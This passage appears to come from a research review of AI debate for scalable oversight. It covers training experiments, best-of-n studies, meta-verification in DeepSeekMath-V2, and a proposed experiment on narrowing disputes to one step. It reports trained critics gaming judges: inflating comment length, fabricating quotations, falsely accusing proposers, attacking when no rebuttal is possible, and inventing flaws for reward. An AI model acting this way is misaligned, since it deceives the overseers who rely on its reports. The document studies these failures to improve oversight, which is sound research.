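Training on the known answers gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and that limit (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues considered the lasting accuracy more important than the small gain at the peak. In a subject without known answers, nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy began to fall.

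Their judge had to do more than check a step. They point out that a judge who notices a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the final answer is wrong, perhaps by solving the problem alone. They expected this to remove some of debate's theoretical advantage. If the judge only had to decide whether the disputed step was valid, it would not need to know whether the final answer was right.

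In another experiment, the proposer had to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, and there was no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary comparison condition and then fell quickly. Numbered steps alone therefore did not protect the judge, but nobody used the numbers to direct the judge to a disputed step.

### Spurious criticism

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no limit on the length of its visible comments, it wrote longer and longer ones, won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising comments longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, while still letting the critic reason privately at any length.

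Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, report that even with limits, the critic's style was not what they had hoped for. It used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Some of its objections were real, such as those about skipped steps, but others were quibbles about wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

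The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when it was given both a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. It also focused more on the mathematical details when it was given a rebuttal, although the proposer's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations too. Rebuttals made no difference with the ordinary judge.

Another team had trained debaters in July 2026 on MATH, a set of competition problems that current models find easier. The team's critic also commented on whole solutions, its judge decided whether to accept them, and its debates did not recurse. The critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In the longer format, it would first agree that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge, a much smaller model, increasingly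 rejected correct solutions.

The proposer's accuracy rose anyway. A proposer can learn from a judge as long as correct solutions score higher than wrong ones on average. If the judge accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, it rejects most of the correct ones, but the proposer still gains by being correct. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the judge understands the debates.

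The two experiments had conflicting results on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other team's debaters had little left to learn, because solving and judging the problems were already easy for them. The other team had also limited each response to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which Kenton and colleagues considered an artificial handicap. Their own limit on the critic's visible comments may have mattered as much.

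In training, only the proposer's solution has to be good, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies if this improves the solutions. In a narrowed debate, the judge rules on the objection itself, so a false objection that sounds convincing decides the case. But narrowing also lets the proposer challenge the objection in a further round, where the critic has more room to explain it. Google DeepMind's critic had no further round, and Kenton and colleagues list its inability to explain subtle errors as a drawback of their limit.

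### More rounds with the best of many answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, looked for the same kinds of exploitation without training a model. In its *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the critic had to attack specific parts of a solution and could not concede, but it could raise several flaws at once. The judge decided whether the whole solution was correct, and the debate did not recurse.

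For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and submitted the one the judge rated highest. Increasing n stands in for more training. If the judge's approval rises with n while the share of correct solutions falls, the proposer is exploiting the judge.

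The main experiments used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. For the proofs, the judge could not run Lean and had to decide whether each one would pass its checks. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and Lean. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean, the only mathematics in the study. On Lean, letting the proposer think for longer helped more than adding debate rounds. Arcadia Alignment found that deeper debates are generally harder to exploit, but for mathematics this therefore holds only up to the first critique.

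Selecting the most persuasive of ten critiques made no clear difference to accuracy. Such selection is a much weaker pressure than training, and Arcadia Alignment thought its questions might also have been too easy to show a benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a fixed critic did no better than none.

One of the published programming critiques is relevant to narrowing a debate to one step. A program used a formula for the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a network. The critic tested the formula on three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. The formula gives 6, but the critic said the right value was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being correct.

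The formula is wrong, but so is the critic's value of 4. The correct value is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first end, one to return to the middle, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The judge reached the right verdict partly by relying on a false step. In a narrowed debate, the proposer could have disputed the 4 and won even though its program was faulty.

### Checking whether a reported error is real

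Narrowing assumes that a judge can assess an objection more easily than find the error unaided. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, relied on a similar assumption to train a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A verifier model lists as many problems with a proof as it finds, and a second model reads the whole proof and checks the full list together, rather than deciding one isolated step. This is not a debate, since no opponent defends the proof, and it involves no recursion.

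The verifier also scores the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, it earned its reward by matching experts' scores. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained the second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing a flaw would reduce the reward.

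The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly. But in the last two rounds of training, the two models replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that their labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

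To label a new proof, the researchers ran the verifier many times and had several meta-verifier runs vote on each reported problem. They found that checking reported problems was easier than finding them, and that models learned to check them from fewer examples. This is the best evidence here for judging only the objections. It does not extend to errors that nobody can locate. A proof passes if none of the runs finds a real problem, so an obfuscated argument would probably get the top score.

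### Experiments that single out one step

In Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), a verifier decides isolated disputes among three solutions that one model wrote to the same question. A program finds places where two solutions make conflicting claims about the same thing, and no critic argues for either side. The verifier sees the question, the two claims and some nearby context, but not the solutions' final answers as such. It checks up to three disputes, and there is no recursion.

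In one question, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, another 60 leave, and then all those still outside come back. The model gave three different answers for how many come back at the end, 90, 15 and 75. One solution added 30 and 60 without subtracting the 15 that had already returned, while another calculated (30 − 15) + 60. The verifier decided between these two claims, and the model then corrected its answer to 75.

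Liu and colleagues compared the method with taking the most common of the same three answers. The method raised average accuracy over five sets of questions from 72.1 to 72.7 percent with one model and from 66.2 to 66.6 percent with another. On 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems, it got 5 more answers right with one model and 11 more with the other. The verifier was larger than the models it corrected, so the experiment does not show whether a weak judge could do the same. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the verifier does better by judging the isolated claims than by reading the whole solutions.

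Other experiments use separate parts of narrowing:

- In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a critic must quote the first sentence that makes a mathematics answer wrong. Some critics try to help and others try to mislead, and the model that wrote the answer has to tell which. There is no separate judge.
- In *SPC* (2025), one model replaces a correct step with a false one, and a critic has to judge it. To make sure that a replacement really is harmful, the researchers let another model finish the solution many times. It must succeed at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the false one.
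- *DeepCritic* (2025) asks a model to review a criticism of one numbered step and decide whether that step is correct, with the whole solution in view.
- *Reasoning Jury* (2026) has several models cite a numbered step when they report a defect.
- *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) does use recursion, but through critiques of critiques, not smaller and smaller parts of a derivation.

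None of these combines the parts into a debate that recurses until a judge has to decide a single step.

Requiring a critic to name a step does not ensure that it has found the error. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models sound physics solutions together with a false "known correct" answer that contradicted them, the share of solutions the models marked as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the newly marked cases, the models placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. A model that has already rejected a conclusion may therefore name a step even if it has found no error there. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, except that the conclusion really is false.

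### A test that would isolate narrowing

A direct test would vary only how much of the argument the judge sees. Researchers would run and save a set of recursive debates that must end on one disputed step, then randomly assign judges to two groups. One group would see the whole derivation and everything the debaters said. The other would see only the disputed step, the earlier results and definitions it relies on, and what the debaters said about that step. Both groups would have the same limit for deciding which debater was right, such as five minutes for a person or a fixed amount of reasoning for a model.

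Both groups judge the same debates, so a better critic or a luckier choice of step could not explain a difference between them. A third group could see the whole derivation with the disputed step marked. If it did as well as the second group, the benefit would come from knowing where to look, not from having less to read.

The derivations should have several lengths, such as 8, 64 and 512 steps. A judge can read eight steps in five minutes, so narrowing may make no difference at that length. If narrowing works, judges who see the whole derivation should become less accurate as it gets longer, while judges who see only the disputed step should stay about as accurate.

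That will only happen if the debaters keep finding the error. Researchers should therefore also record how often debates about a false derivation end on a false step. Call this share r. Let a be the chance that a judge rejects a false step and b the chance that a judge accepts a sound one. Judges who see only the last step will then reject a false derivation with probability

r · a + (1 − r) · (1 − b)

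If judges reject 90 percent of false steps and accept 90 percent of valid ones, they reject 90 percent of false derivations when the debaters always narrow the dispute to the error, 50 percent when they do so half of the time, and 18 percent when they do so one time in ten. Final verdicts alone therefore cannot show whether a low rejection rate comes from a poor judge or from a critic who guesses which step to dispute.

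To measure r, researchers need to know which steps are false, and people often disagree about this. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step was the first false one. One solution is to take proofs that Lean has checked, write them out in ordinary language and alter a step in some of them. Models' own mistakes may differ from planted ones, so the test should also include real errors that several experts have located independently. The verdict should be about whether the derivation is sound, so that the judge does not have to work out the final answer.

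Some derivations should be sound, with a critic required to attack them anyway, to show how often spurious criticism wins in each format. Others should be deliberately obfuscated, because earlier experiments were too underpowered to detect this problem, as Irving noted in 2025. If one derivation in twenty had an error that no debater could locate, a study of 28 questions would have about a one in four chance of including no such derivation. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent at each of three lengths would take about 1,200 verdicts across the two main groups.

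At least some of the judges should be people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people and weaker AI models debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after a debate, while the effect on the weaker models' accuracy ranged from a gain to a loss. The debates were about factual claims and had no derivations to narrow, but they give a reason not to assume that a result with model judges will hold for people.
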